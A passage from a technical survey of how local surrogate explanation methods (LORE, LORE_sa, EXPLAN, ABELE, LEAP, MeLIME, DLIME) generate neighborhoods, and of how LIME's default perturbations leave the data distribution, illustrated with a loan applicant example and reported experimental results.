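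The closest experimental evidence comes from *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, although its samples are drawn around the instance rather than the decision boundary, and its scores measure how well surrogates match predicted probabilities. Its method, HF-LIME, samples as LEMON does but replaces the linear surrogate with one made of connected linear pieces, so comparing the two shows how much error comes from using a linear surrogate. The table gives their root mean squared errors on the wine dataset, with LEMON's first.

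| Kernel width | Naive Bayes | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 / 0.003 | 0.007 / 0.008 | 0.018 / 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.071 / 0.065 | 0.142 / 0.051 | 0.082 / 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.224 / 0.188 | 0.205 / 0.106 | 0.120 / 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.282 / 0.226 | 0.339 / 0.203 | 0.120 / 0.065 |

At the smallest width, the straight line is as good as the bent one for the two smooth models, but its error for the forest is more than three times as large. At a width of 0.5, the line is also inadequate for the neural network. The pattern is less clear in the diabetes data, where the line's error for the neural network is 0.015 even at a width of 0.1, against 0.001 for the bent surrogate, though an error of 0.015 in a probability rarely matters.

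A user of LS can test whether a straight line fits the boundary near x_border by drawing fresh points around it and counting how often the surrogate and the black box assign the same class. The user should count each side of the boundary separately, since a surrogate can get most points right by predicting the larger class too often. If agreement stays poor as the ball shrinks, the boundary probably has a corner there, and a small decision tree would describe it better than a line.

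## Generating neighbors with a genetic algorithm

A decision tree can follow a corner in the boundary, but only if it has samples on both sides. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) uses a genetic algorithm to generate such samples. The algorithm keeps a population of candidates, gives each a fitness score, and builds the next population from altered copies of the fittest. The paper's method, LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), fits a tree to the final population and extracts rules from it, such as "refuse if income is at most 2,600 euros and employment at most 19 months". LORE works on tabular data and, like Growing Spheres, needs only the predicted class.

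### From copies of the applicant to a neighborhood

LORE runs the search twice, once for neighbors in the applicant's class and once for neighbors in the other class.

1. Start with 500 identical copies of x.
2. Select the fittest candidates.
3. Cross over about half of them. Two-point crossover picks two parents and two features at random and swaps the parents' values for those features.
4. Mutate about a fifth of the candidates by replacing some of their values. The new values come from each feature's empirical distribution, meaning the values in the data and how often they occur.
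5. Query the black box about the new candidates, compute their fitness and return to step 2. Stop after ten generations.

The two final populations together form the neighborhood of 1,000 equally weighted samples. Crossover has no effect in the first generation because all parents are identical, so the first differences must come from mutation. Later, crossover can combine one candidate's higher income with another's longer time in her job.

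The number of generations in LORE has an effect similar to that of a kernel width, although Guidotti and colleagues call the method parameter-free and the user sets no kernel width. Early populations contain mutants from all over the data, and later ones cluster more tightly. Guidotti and colleagues chose ten generations because by then, on a German credit dataset, fitness was close to its maximum and the tree's size had settled.

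According to the paper's text, LORE returns the fittest candidates, but the pseudocode scores the last generation's mutants and then returns the whole population without another round of selection. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would keep about 100 new mutants in each half regardless of their scores, some of them probably in the wrong class.

### Scoring three candidates by hand

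The two runs differ only in the first term of the fitness function, which the search maximizes:

same class: I[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

different class: I[f(z) ≠ f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − I[z = x]

Here f gives the predicted class, and I is 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes exact copies of x. The distance d lies between 0 and 1 and combines two kinds of features:

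d(x, z) = (h/m) · SimpleMatch(x, z) + ((m − h)/m) · NormEuclid(x, z)

Of the m features, h are categorical. SimpleMatch is the share of categorical features that differ, and NormEuclid is a normalized Euclidean distance over the numerical ones.

Suppose the bank also records whether an applicant rents or owns her home, and our applicant rents. Then m is 4 and h is 1, so owning a home instead adds 0.25 to the distance. For the numerical part, we can divide each difference by the feature's range and take the root mean square. If incomes span 6,000 euros, earning 2,700 instead of 2,400 adds 0.75 · √(0.05²/3), or about 0.022.

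| Candidate | Decision | Distance | Same-class fitness | Different-class fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant herself | refused | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Earns 2,500 | refused | 0.007 | 1.993 | 0.993 |
| Earns 2,700 | accepted | 0.022 | 0.978 | 1.978 |
| Earns 3,000 and owns her home | accepted | 0.293 | 0.707 | 1.707 |

In the different-class run, every accepted candidate scores at least 1 and every refused one scores less. Once the population contains enough accepted candidates, selection therefore drops the refused ones and favors the accepted ones closest to the applicant. These gather just across the nearest part of the boundary. Without the class term, selection would draw both halves of the neighborhood toward the applicant. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) omits this term and describes LORE's fitness as the distance alone.

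Until a mutant is accepted, though, nothing guides the search across the decision boundary. A refused candidate who earns 2,650 scores 0.982, less than the one who earns 2,500, although the first is much closer to getting the loan. Selection pulls the population back toward the applicant until a mutation happens to cross the boundary. With about 1,000 mutants over ten generations, a crossing is likely if changing one feature is enough, but much less likely if several must change together.

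The same-class half has a different problem because its samples cluster around the applicant instead of along the boundary. If most refused samples have incomes below 2,500 euros and the accepted ones have incomes of at least 2,700, the tree can split anywhere between those values and still classify every sample correctly.

The choice of distance seems to matter less. On the German data, replacing normalized Euclidean distance with cosine distance lowered the tree's agreement with the black box on x from 0.966 to 0.938, which Guidotti and colleagues do not consider a notable difference.

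### LORE against four other generators

The applicant's path through the tree gives the rule that explains her refusal. LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which are the paths to the other class with the fewest conditions she fails to meet. If some samples cross the decision boundary through a change in income and others through a change in length of employment, LORE can report the two changes as separate rules instead of blending them.

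The experiments use three scores. The hit rate is the share of instances for which the tree and the black box predict the same class. Fidelity measures their agreement on the generated samples with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for one class. The counterfactual hit rate is how often the black box agrees with the tree after an instance is changed just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule.

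Guidotti and colleagues averaged these scores over three datasets (German credit, COMPAS and the Adult census dataset) and three types of black box. All four alternatives start from the 100 test cases nearest to x. Random augmentation adds random samples to those cases, and random oversampling then repeats samples from the rarer class until the classes are balanced. Instance selection instead removes samples from the augmented set.

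| Generator | Hit rate | Fidelity | Counterfactual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.588 |
| Random oversampling | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.491 |
| Random augmentation | 0.946 | 0.904 | 0.494 |
| Instance selection | 0.916 | 0.869 | 0.501 |
| 100 nearest test cases | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.349 |

The paper claims that LORE beat all the other generators, but oversampling had a slightly higher hit rate. The 100 nearest cases are also a weak baseline, because they make up half of the German test set, which has only 200 people.

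LORE's lead in fidelity is harder to interpret because fidelity is an F1 score, which depends on class balance. In another experiment, Guidotti and colleagues fitted one global tree to the whole German test set. The tree had a hit rate of 0.880 but a fidelity of 0.571 on the same predictions for 200 people. Twenty-four errors would produce both scores if the tree correctly identified only 16 people in the rarer class. A balanced neighborhood avoids this effect. Oversampling, which only repeats existing samples, raises fidelity from 0.904 to 0.965, and the genetic search adds another 0.028. Fidelity is also measured on the samples used to fit the tree, a circularity that a later section examines.

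Counterfactual hit rates are much lower. LORE has the highest, but the black box gives the predicted outcome for only about 59 percent of its counterfactuals. The gap between the two halves may be part of the reason. For example, if the tree splits at 2,550 euros, LORE's counterfactual applicant earns just over 2,550, and the bank still refuses her.

### Where LIME wins

To compare LORE with LIME, Guidotti and colleagues varied the number of features in LIME's explanations from two to ten and kept the best score. The table shows hit rates, with LORE's first.

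| Black box | German credit | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.925 / 0.880 | 0.941 / 0.826 | 0.901 / 0.824 |
| Neural network | 0.980 / 1.000 | 0.987 / 0.902 | 0.918 / 0.998 |
| Support vector machine | 1.000 / 0.966 | 0.997 / 0.900 | 0.985 / 0.987 |

LORE has a higher hit rate than LIME in six of the nine comparisons, including all three with random forests, whose staircase boundaries suit a tree. LIME scores higher for the neural networks on the German and adult data and, barely, for the support vector machine on adult. Guidotti and colleagues say that LORE's score is close to 1 even where it is lower, which is a generous description of the case where LORE scores 0.918 and LIME 0.998. The hit rate is also a weak test of locality, since a global surrogate can score well on it too.

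### Merging five neighborhoods

Two runs of LORE on the same instance can produce different rules. Guidotti and colleagues explained each instance ten times and used the Jaccard index to measure how much the features in the rules overlapped. The index averaged 0.69 for the neural network on the German data, about the score of two five-feature rules that share four features. It averaged 0.87 for the support vector machine on adult. Anchor, a rule-based method from LIME's creators, was less stable in both cases. It scored 0.32 to 0.67 for support vector machines on these two datasets and 0.53 for the German neural network.

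*Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022) describes LORE_sa, a method meant to reduce this variation. LORE_sa generates five neighborhoods, fits a tree to each and merges the trees into one. It starts again if the merged tree misclassifies x, which happened in 0.4 percent of cases. It also discards counterfactual applicants whom the black box doesn't accept.

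They tested LORE_sa on ten tabular datasets with four types of black box. One measure of instability was the largest difference between explanations of the same instance over five runs, which was 0.107 for LORE_sa, 0.259 for LORE, 0.159 for LIME and 0.017 for SHAP. The merged rules cover more of the neighborhood (74 percent instead of 49), but their precision, the share of covered samples in the predicted class, drops from 0.993 to 0.772. A variant uses the five trees to label the five pooled neighborhoods, then fits a single tree to them instead of merging. Its precision is 0.998 and its instability is also 0.107, so the gain in stability seems to come from using five neighborhoods, not from the merge.

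In tests on synthetic black boxes with known important features, LORE_sa identified these features better than its competitors when there were at most 16 features in total. With more features, it did about as well as LIME and SHAP on rule-based black boxes and slightly worse on linear ones.

The genetic search takes many queries. LORE evaluates about 10,000 candidates per explanation, twice LIME's default number of samples. LORE_sa uses 20 generations for each of ten populations, or about 100,000 evaluations. Explaining one prediction of a support vector machine on the adult dataset took 62 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for LIME, and the average over all datasets and black boxes was more than five minutes. The genetic search accounts for over 90 percent of the running time, although the ten searches could run in parallel.

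### A fitness function that loses the balance

LORE_sa also changes the fitness function. If the black box returns probabilities, the different-class run now minimizes

d(x, z) + 1 − l(x, z)

where l is the cosine distance between the black box's probabilities for x and for z. Exact copies of x get an infinite score. The new function can guide the search before any candidate crosses the boundary, because a change in probability already counts. But crossing the boundary no longer earns a reward of its own.

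Suppose the bank's model gives the three candidates from the earlier table repayment probabilities of 0.45, 0.51 and 0.98. Our applicant's is 0.44.

| Candidate | Decision | Old fitness (higher is better) | New fitness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 2,500 | refused | 0.993 | 1.007 |
| Earns 2,700 | accepted | 1.978 | 1.012 |
| Earns 3,000 and owns her home | accepted | 1.707 | 0.927 |

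Under the new function, the candidate just across the boundary drops from first to last, behind a candidate the bank refuses. The function favors candidates whose probability differs a lot from the applicant's, which can pull the samples well past the boundary.

This formula doesn't guarantee a balanced neighborhood, although Guidotti and colleagues state that joining the two halves does. Their results suggest that the neighborhood is sometimes unbalanced. On the German data, the average rule covers 87 percent of the neighborhood with a precision of 1.00, so at least 87 percent of the samples in the neighborhood must belong to the same class as x.

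LORE_sa's silhouette score is higher than LORE's, 0.569 against 0.408, and this has been counted in its favor. The score rises when samples of the other class are farther from x than samples of x's own class. It therefore rewards separation between the classes, but locating the boundary requires samples close to it on both sides.

A user can restore the old ranking by passing only predicted classes to LORE_sa. Then l is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match, so every accepted candidate again ranks above every refused one.

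When Guidotti and colleagues replaced the genetic search with random generation, fidelity on the adult dataset fell from 0.99 to 0.87. For neural networks, however, the random neighborhoods gave rules with about three conditions instead of seven, and these rules covered 83 percent of the samples instead of 32. The researchers attribute the simpler rules to a coarser approximation of the decision boundary.

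### EXPLAN and other ways to get a balanced neighborhood

Neither version of LORE rewards variety among its samples. Average fitness in the different-class run would be highest if all 500 samples were copies of the single best candidate, and only mutation and the limited number of generations work against this. Rasouli and Yu warn in *EXPLAN* that genetic algorithms may neglect diversity in this way. Their method moves random samples toward the instance without an evolutionary search.

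EXPLAN draws samples from the distribution of the training data and fits a random forest to the black box's predictions for them. It then splits each of the forest's predictions into contributions from each feature. Suppose a sampled customer owes 3,400 euros and earns 4,000. If her debt contributes about as much to the forest's predictions as our applicant's debt of 3,000 does, EXPLAN changes it to 3,000. If her income contributes differently from the applicant's, it stays at 4,000. This moves the samples closer to the applicant but keeps the differences that affect the forest's predictions.

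EXPLAN next clusters the samples in each class and selects at least a minimum number of representative samples from each class. SMOTE, an oversampling method, adds synthetic samples to the smaller class, and a decision tree provides the rule. Rasouli and Yu report good fidelity, precision and stability compared with LIME, LORE and Anchor. The method depends on how well the forest approximates the black box across the whole dataset. Resetting a feature can also change the black box's prediction if that feature interacts with others, even when its contribution looked the same.

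Some recent methods do not use a genetic search. *ReasonX* (2026) also explains predictions with a local decision tree but uses a random neighborhood, while *ABLE* balances its neighborhood with adversarial pairs.

### Searching in a compressed image space

LORE's mutations are a form of marginal sampling, so they can produce applicants with contradictory features. The distance term removes many of the extreme cases, but a small contradiction may barely lower an applicant's fitness. Guidotti and colleagues acknowledge that LORE_sa assumes independent features and may ignore correlations such as that between age and education. For images, LORE_sa switches superpixels off, so its samples can look as unnatural as LIME's.

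ABELE moves the search to a space where most points correspond to plausible images. In *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) first train an adversarial autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers (four for a handwritten digit, 16 for a small color photograph) and reconstructs it from them. The genetic algorithm mutates and recombines these numbers instead of pixels. A second network, the discriminator, rejects candidates that don't resemble compressed real images. ABELE decodes the rest, classifies the resulting images with the black box, and fits a decision tree that predicts those labels from the compressed versions.

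A user couldn't interpret the tree's rules, because the compressed features have no names. ABELE therefore shows images that satisfy the rules, some in the original class and some in another. For a handwritten nine, one of these images had a gap at the top of the loop, and the black box classified it as a four.

On three image datasets, ABELE's tree was more faithful than LIME's linear surrogate when the black box was a random forest. LIME was slightly more faithful for the neural networks, though its scores varied more. Each method's fidelity was again measured on its own neighborhood.

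The autoencoder also limits what ABELE can explain. Its typical reconstruction error on test digits was about 44 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. The black box may classify a reconstruction differently from the original, and the tree learns only from decoded images. ABELE's effectiveness also depends on the quality of the encoder and decoder in *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2021), which applies the method to medical images. If the autoencoder smooths away a small irregularity at the edge of a lesion, the genetic search can't test whether that irregularity affected the diagnosis.

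## Why default perturbations leave the data distribution

LIME's default samplers change each feature of an applicant's record, each word of a sentence or each region of a photograph independently, so many of the resulting samples are unlike anything in the training data. ABELE, by contrast, uses an autoencoder to keep its search among plausible images.

### Tables: independent draws

The default binning rules out negative debts like those in the earlier example, but it can't prevent impossible combinations because LIME still draws each column separately.

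Suppose the bank also records age and years of work, which have a correlation of 0.9. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 years, and their means are 42 and 20. A quarter of LIME's samples then fall into the youngest bin, under 34, and a quarter into the bin with the longest careers, over 28 years. LIME draws the two features independently, so one sample in 16 falls into both bins. About one in 15,000 real customers would. A default run of 5,000 samples contains about 310 of these combinations, most of which describe someone who started work before the age of one.

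We can count all the unlikely combinations by measuring both features in standard deviations from their means and drawing the ellipse that contains 95 percent of real customers. About 46 percent of LIME's samples fall outside it when binning is off. The ellipse is long and thin because age and experience rise together. The difference between a customer's two standardized values has a standard deviation of 0.45 in the real data, compared with 1.41 when the two features are drawn independently.

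The share outside grows with the number of correlated features. The table assumes normal data and the same correlation between every pair.

| Features | Outside, correlation 0.5 | Outside, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 46% |
| 3 | 16% | 69% |
| 5 | 25% | 90% |
| 10 | 43% | 99.4% |

Each added feature adds another constraint that a sample must meet to resemble the real data. With ten correlated features, real customers vary widely in one direction and only a little in the other nine, so an independent draw must stay within a narrow range in all nine. Even at a moderate correlation of 0.5, 43 percent of the samples fall outside that range.

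Perturbing categorical features can also produce points outside the data distribution. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

### Text and images: missing parts

Deleting words can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give this example in *LIME-LLM* and argue that a classifier trained on natural text is unreliable on such input. Replacing the missing word with a placeholder keeps the word order, but the result can also be ungrammatical, as *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2020) points out.

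The effect of broken grammar depends on the black box. A classifier that only counts words can't detect it, so "movie bad" is just a shorter text. The worst case is a model that classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, one of the tasks Mihaila and colleagues use. Deleting almost any word can make a correct sentence ungrammatical, so the prediction changes whichever word is removed, and the surrogate gives weight to nearly all of them.

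For images, LIME covers the missing superpixels with flat gray patches, which don't replace parts of the scene in real photographs. The patches can also make the image resemble a different object. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of a photograph of a flatworm, and the convolutional network ResNet-50 classified the results as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling. A superpixel's coefficient therefore mixes the effect of losing that part of the image with the effect of adding a flat patch, and the regression cannot separate them.

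### What the black box does without data

Training selects a model by its errors on the training data, so it does not constrain the model's output in regions without data. Two models can make the same prediction for every real customer but different predictions for a 24-year-old with 38 years of work experience. Sarpong and Commey describe a model's behavior on such inputs as extrapolation, and a surrogate fitted to these inputs may describe the extrapolation instead of what the model learned.

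To study how models extrapolate, Hooker and Mentch trained random forests on 200 simulated points in which the target equals the first feature plus a little noise. The second feature has no effect on the target but is strongly correlated with the first. Where there was data, the forests' predictions followed the first feature. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, their predictions also depended on the second feature.

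This happens because every tree assigns a point in an empty corner to one of its leaves. The leaf averages training points from one end of the data or the other, depending on which feature the tree split on there. Averaging over many trees gives a prediction somewhere in between. A surrogate fitted to samples in these corners would give the second feature a nonzero coefficient, although that feature has no effect on the target. Neural networks extrapolated differently. Across 100 networks trained on the same kind of data, predictions varied much more away from the data than near it.

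In a larger simulation, Hooker and Mentch showed how this distorts permutation importance, which measures a feature's importance by shuffling its column and recording how much the model's error increases. LIME's default sampling for tables has about the same effect as shuffling every column at once. The simulation's target was a weighted sum of ten features, five of which had a coefficient of 1. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regressions. When two of the features with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked that pair above the other three for the forests and networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2.

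The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, because a linear model continues along the same line outside the data. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible black box. More training data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when the correlation was strong, even with 5,000 observations. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) repeated the ten-feature test and again found incorrect importance values for the correlated pair under ordinary shuffling.

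Hooker and Mentch also compared importance measures on real data about hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it and queried the existing random forest, but unimportant when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data. Extrapolation may explain part of this difference. But retraining also lets correlated features stand in for temperature, which would lower its importance even without extrapolation.

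Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but the model's output on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on the designer's choices and the random seed used in training. They partly accept the defense, considered in a later section, that LIME's surrogate is correct because the black box does return these outputs. For a single trained model, they write, it is clear why the confidence dropped, since only the input changed.

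They illustrate this with a model that rates the sentiment of single words. To explain a rating, the method replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in the classifier's training data. Suppose two training runs agree on every real word and rate "fine" at 0.5, but one rates the mask token at 0.3 and the other at 0.7. Masking "fine" lowers the rating by 0.2 in the first model and raises it by 0.2 in the second, so the explanations have opposite signs even though the models rate every real word the same.

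### Measurements of the shift

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, tested whether LIME's samples come from the same distribution as real data. They trained a support vector machine to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. For each of 717 test posts, they compared a set of LIME samples with the most similar training posts. Their statistical test used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. They applied it separately to the inputs and to the classifier's outputs, at the 5 percent level. The table shows how often the test found a difference.

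| Set size | Inputs differ | Outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 5 | 95% | 29% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% |

The rates rise with set size mainly because larger samples make any difference easier to detect, so the table doesn't show that the shift itself grows. A detected difference also doesn't prove that the samples are unrealistic. A hundred careful rewrites of one post, all written by people, would still differ from a hundred separate posts. The problem is worse in the image experiment, where the test found a difference for all 188 images, because it compares altered copies of one photograph with random photographs from the same predicted class.

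Rahnama and Boström also found that the surrogates had low fidelity, and that in some cases fidelity was lower where the shift was larger. This is a correlation, and long or unusual posts might cause both the larger shift and the lower fidelity.

Jain and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they examined how the black box's predictions change. They removed square patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs. Before the removal, ResNet-50's predictions were spread roughly evenly over the classes. With half of each image blacked out at random, many predictions shifted to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. When a quarter of the image was missing, most of the changed predictions already had little to do with the original object. Predictions also changed quickly when they removed the least relevant patches first, so lost information is unlikely to be the main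 cause.

Default LIME samples for images are missing about half the picture, which is well past that point. Jain and colleagues reached similar conclusions using fills other than black.

They also ran LIME with eight different fill colors and compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colors. For ResNet-50, these patches overlapped hardly more than those from random explanations. A vision transformer, which can leave out missing patches instead of filling them in, mostly kept its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing.

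When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, its predictions became much more stable under the same removals. Removing the patches that LIME ranked highest now changed the prediction faster than removing random patches, which had not been true before. The images lost as much information as before, which suggests that the earlier problems arose at least partly because the network had not been trained on black patches.

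Hase and colleagues found something similar for text. They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two classification tasks and removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random. For BERT on one task, they also trained versions on texts with most words removed, which raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 percentage points. Across six datasets, such training lowered accuracy on intact texts by only 0.7 points on average.

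Accuracy also depended on how the words were removed. With the same words missing, the model was up to 10 points less accurate when they were replaced with zeros than when they were replaced with the mask token. Averaging its predictions over plausible replacements from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it produces the most natural sentences. Hase and colleagues use accuracy as a proxy for how familiar an input is to the model, and this result shows the weakness of that proxy. If the language model replaces "bad" with "good", the sentence is still natural, but its correct label has changed.

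Training on incomplete texts also made LIME's explanations look worse. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing the words LIME marked as important lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 52 points on average, compared with 36 points for models trained on incomplete texts. The 16-point difference is only a rough estimate because the models are different, but it suggests that unfamiliar input can make an explanation look better than it is.

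Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied the effect in medical images, text and tables in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one brain scan, masking irrelevant areas changed a correct prediction of "tumor" to "healthy", even though the tumor remained visible. The distortion was strongly related to how much of the input was missing. They argue that it is often superficial, because a simple linear correction to the model's outputs removed much of it and often matched or outperformed retraining.

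Their measure compares only how often the model predicts each class, so it could be zero even if many individual predictions are wrong. They also report higher accuracy on masked inputs, which partly answers this concern. But a surrogate fitted to the corrected outputs explains the corrected model, and the bank's decisions come from the original. Sridhar and colleagues also note that a model can behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones, which can make explanations based on those inputs misleading.

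### Why the kernel does not repair it

Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because they treat it as approximating the model's slope near real data. That description is accurate when the neighborhood is very small, but LIME's default neighborhood for tabular data is nearly global.

A narrower kernel doesn't fix the problem either, because it weights samples only by their distance from the instance. *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets* (2025) treats closeness and agreement with the data distribution as separate requirements for a neighborhood. Two samples generated around a 24-year-old applicant with two years of work show the difference.

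| Sample | Distance | Weight at default width, 1.06 | Weight at width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24, 14 years of work | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Aged 36, 14 years of work | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The first person started work at age ten, while the second is an ordinary customer. The kernel still gives the first more weight, because only one of her features differs from the applicant's. Narrowing the kernel to a width of 0.5 increases her weight from about 1.6 times the second person's to more than seven times.

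The default kernel slightly reduces the influence of impossible samples. For an applicant who is average on two features correlated at 0.9, it lowers the share of total weight outside the 95 percent ellipse from 46 to 30 percent. With ten such features, the share falls only from 99.4 to 98.9 percent.

Sampling close to the applicant works better for numerical features. If the noise in each of the ten columns has a standard deviation of 0.35, about nine in ten samples around an average applicant stay inside the ellipse. For an unusual applicant on the edge of the ellipse, at least half the samples fall outside it at any noise level, although with little noise most of those are only just outside.

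Text masks remove whole words, so they cannot make arbitrarily small changes to a sentence. Removing "The" from "The movie was bad" leaves "movie was bad", which someone might write, but removing "movie" leaves "The was bad", which is ungrammatical. LIME gives both samples the same weight because each is missing one of the four words.

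## Learning the data distribution for tabular sampling

A bank that wants realistic perturbations for its loan model can use its records of thousands of real customers. The simplest method is to fit the surrogate directly to those records. More complex methods estimate the data distribution near the applicant, or train a neural network to generate plausible synthetic customers.

### Real records

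Zafar and Khan (2019) designed *DLIME* with medical diagnosis in mind and fit the surrogate on real records. The method starts with every training record as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It then keeps the clusters that existed before the largest jump in dissimilarity, which left two clusters in every test. For a new patient, it finds the nearest training record and fits a linear regression to all the records in its cluster.

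Zafar and Khan explained one randomly chosen patient ten times for each combination of three medical datasets and two black boxes. The average Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index) between the features selected in different runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for LIME and was 0 for DLIME. DLIME's distance had to be 0 because nothing in the method is random. They did not test whether the surrogate matches the black box.

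There are reasons to doubt that it does. With only two clusters, a neighborhood contains about half the data on average, so it is hardly local. The hepatitis training set had 64 of the 80 patients with complete records, so each cluster would average about 32 patients, barely enough for a regression on about 20 features. The pseudocode also passes each patient's distance from x to the regression, and Knab and colleagues interpret these distances as weights. An implementer would have to convert them into similarities first, because raw distances would give the most distant patients the most weight.

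Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) argue in *ALIME* that a black box can memorize its training records, so its predictions for them may not show how it treats new ones. Held-out records could be used instead, but there are usually fewer of them.

Even a large dataset is sparse when it has many features. Suppose the bank has 10,000 customers and ten unrelated features. The customer nearest to an average applicant is about 0.9 standard deviations away. For an applicant who is one standard deviation from the mean on every feature, that distance is about 1.5. For this reason, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, reject explanations built only from real neighbors.

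### LEAP: sampling on a flat patch

Real features are usually related, though. If age and years of work rise together, customers lie close to a line, and a method can sample along that line to fill the gaps between them. *Improving the Quality of Explanations with Local Embedding Perturbations* (Jia, Bailey and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called LEAP.

LEAP first estimates how many directions the data vary in near the applicant, a quantity called the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID):

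LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/(k−1)) Σ log(r_j / r_k) ]

Here r_j is the distance to the j-th nearest training record, and the sum runs from j = 1 to k − 1. The estimate depends on how quickly the number of neighbors grows with the radius. Doubling the radius doubles that number on a line and quadruples it on a plane. Four neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, as on a line, give an LID of 1.3, and four at distances 1, √2, √3 and 2, as on a plane, give 2.5. Both estimates are too high because there are so few neighbors. With many neighbors, the estimates approach the true values of 1 and 2.

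The method then works as follows.

1. Take the K training records nearest to x.
2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these records vary most, and keep as many directions as the LID indicates.
3. Project x onto the flat patch that these directions span.
4. Draw points uniformly on the patch and convert them back to the original features. A user can also weight them by exp(−distance), with the distance measured on the patch.

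Jia and colleagues chose five neighbors per feature and 500 samples, using four datasets left out of the final tests. They treated logistic regressions and decision trees as black boxes because the right explanations for these models are known. For logistic regressions, they measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's coefficients and the true ones. Averaged over the eleven datasets in their results, LEAP scored 0.92 and random noise around the instance scored 0.86. For decision trees, they used an F1 score for finding the features on the instance's path, and LEAP averaged 0.88 and random noise 0.83. LEAP was best or tied for best on every dataset.

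The random noise was a weak baseline. Jia and colleagues define it with a standard deviation of 1 on features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so even for a value in the middle of that range, 62 percent of the draws fall outside it. LEAP's samples were more realistic but probably also much closer to the instance, and either difference could explain its better scores. Another baseline, which Jia and colleagues attribute to Laugel and colleagues, averaged only 0.62 on the logistic regressions. It samples around x, with a radius set by the nearest training record in the other class. Local Surrogate samples around the decision boundary instead, so this score is weak evidence about how well it works.

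In a two-dimensional test, Jia and colleagues also measured the LID of the generated samples relative to the training data. It was 1.4 for LEAP and 18.4 for random noise, compared with 1.37 for the real test instances. The LID can far exceed the number of features because a point far outside the data is about equally distant from all its nearest records, which makes the logarithms in the formula close to zero and the LID very large. In practice, the score measures how far a sample is from real data.

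They also explained a random forest's predictions of whether YouTube comments were spam. For each comment, they took the word that most supported the opposite class and repeated it ten times. This flipped the prediction for 95.4 percent of comments using words identified with LEAP, and for 87.3 percent using words identified with LIME's random sampling. The result is encouraging, although comments that repeat a word such as "projects" ten times are themselves far from the training data.

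LEAP works poorly for an applicant who doesn't fit the local pattern. Projection replaces her with the nearest point on the patch, so the samples surround that point instead of her. The samples also don't vary perpendicular to the patch. If age and experience always change together in the samples, the surrogate cannot separate their effects. A later section covers this problem of dividing credit.

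### MeLIME: estimating the density

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose a generator that estimates where the training data lie. An earlier approach confined samples to a geometric hull around the data, but such hulls become impractical with many features.

MeLIME's simplest generator uses a kernel density estimate, as ELI5 does. To make a sample, it finds all training records within a radius r of x, picks one at random and adds normal noise to each feature. The bandwidth h sets the spread of that noise. For our applicant, it might pick a real customer who earns 2,600 euros and owes 2,500, and generate a synthetic one who earns 2,580 and owes 2,620.

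Because each sample starts from a real customer, the samples preserve most relationships between features. In the earlier data, age and experience have a correlation of 0.9. With a bandwidth of 0.3 standard deviations and r large enough to include everyone, about 13 percent of samples fall outside the ellipse that contains 95 percent of real customers, compared with 46 percent of independent draws. With ten features correlated at 0.9, the shares rise to about 43 and 99.4 percent, so the noise distorts the samples much more when a table has many features. A smaller bandwidth reduces this distortion but makes the samples near copies of the training records.

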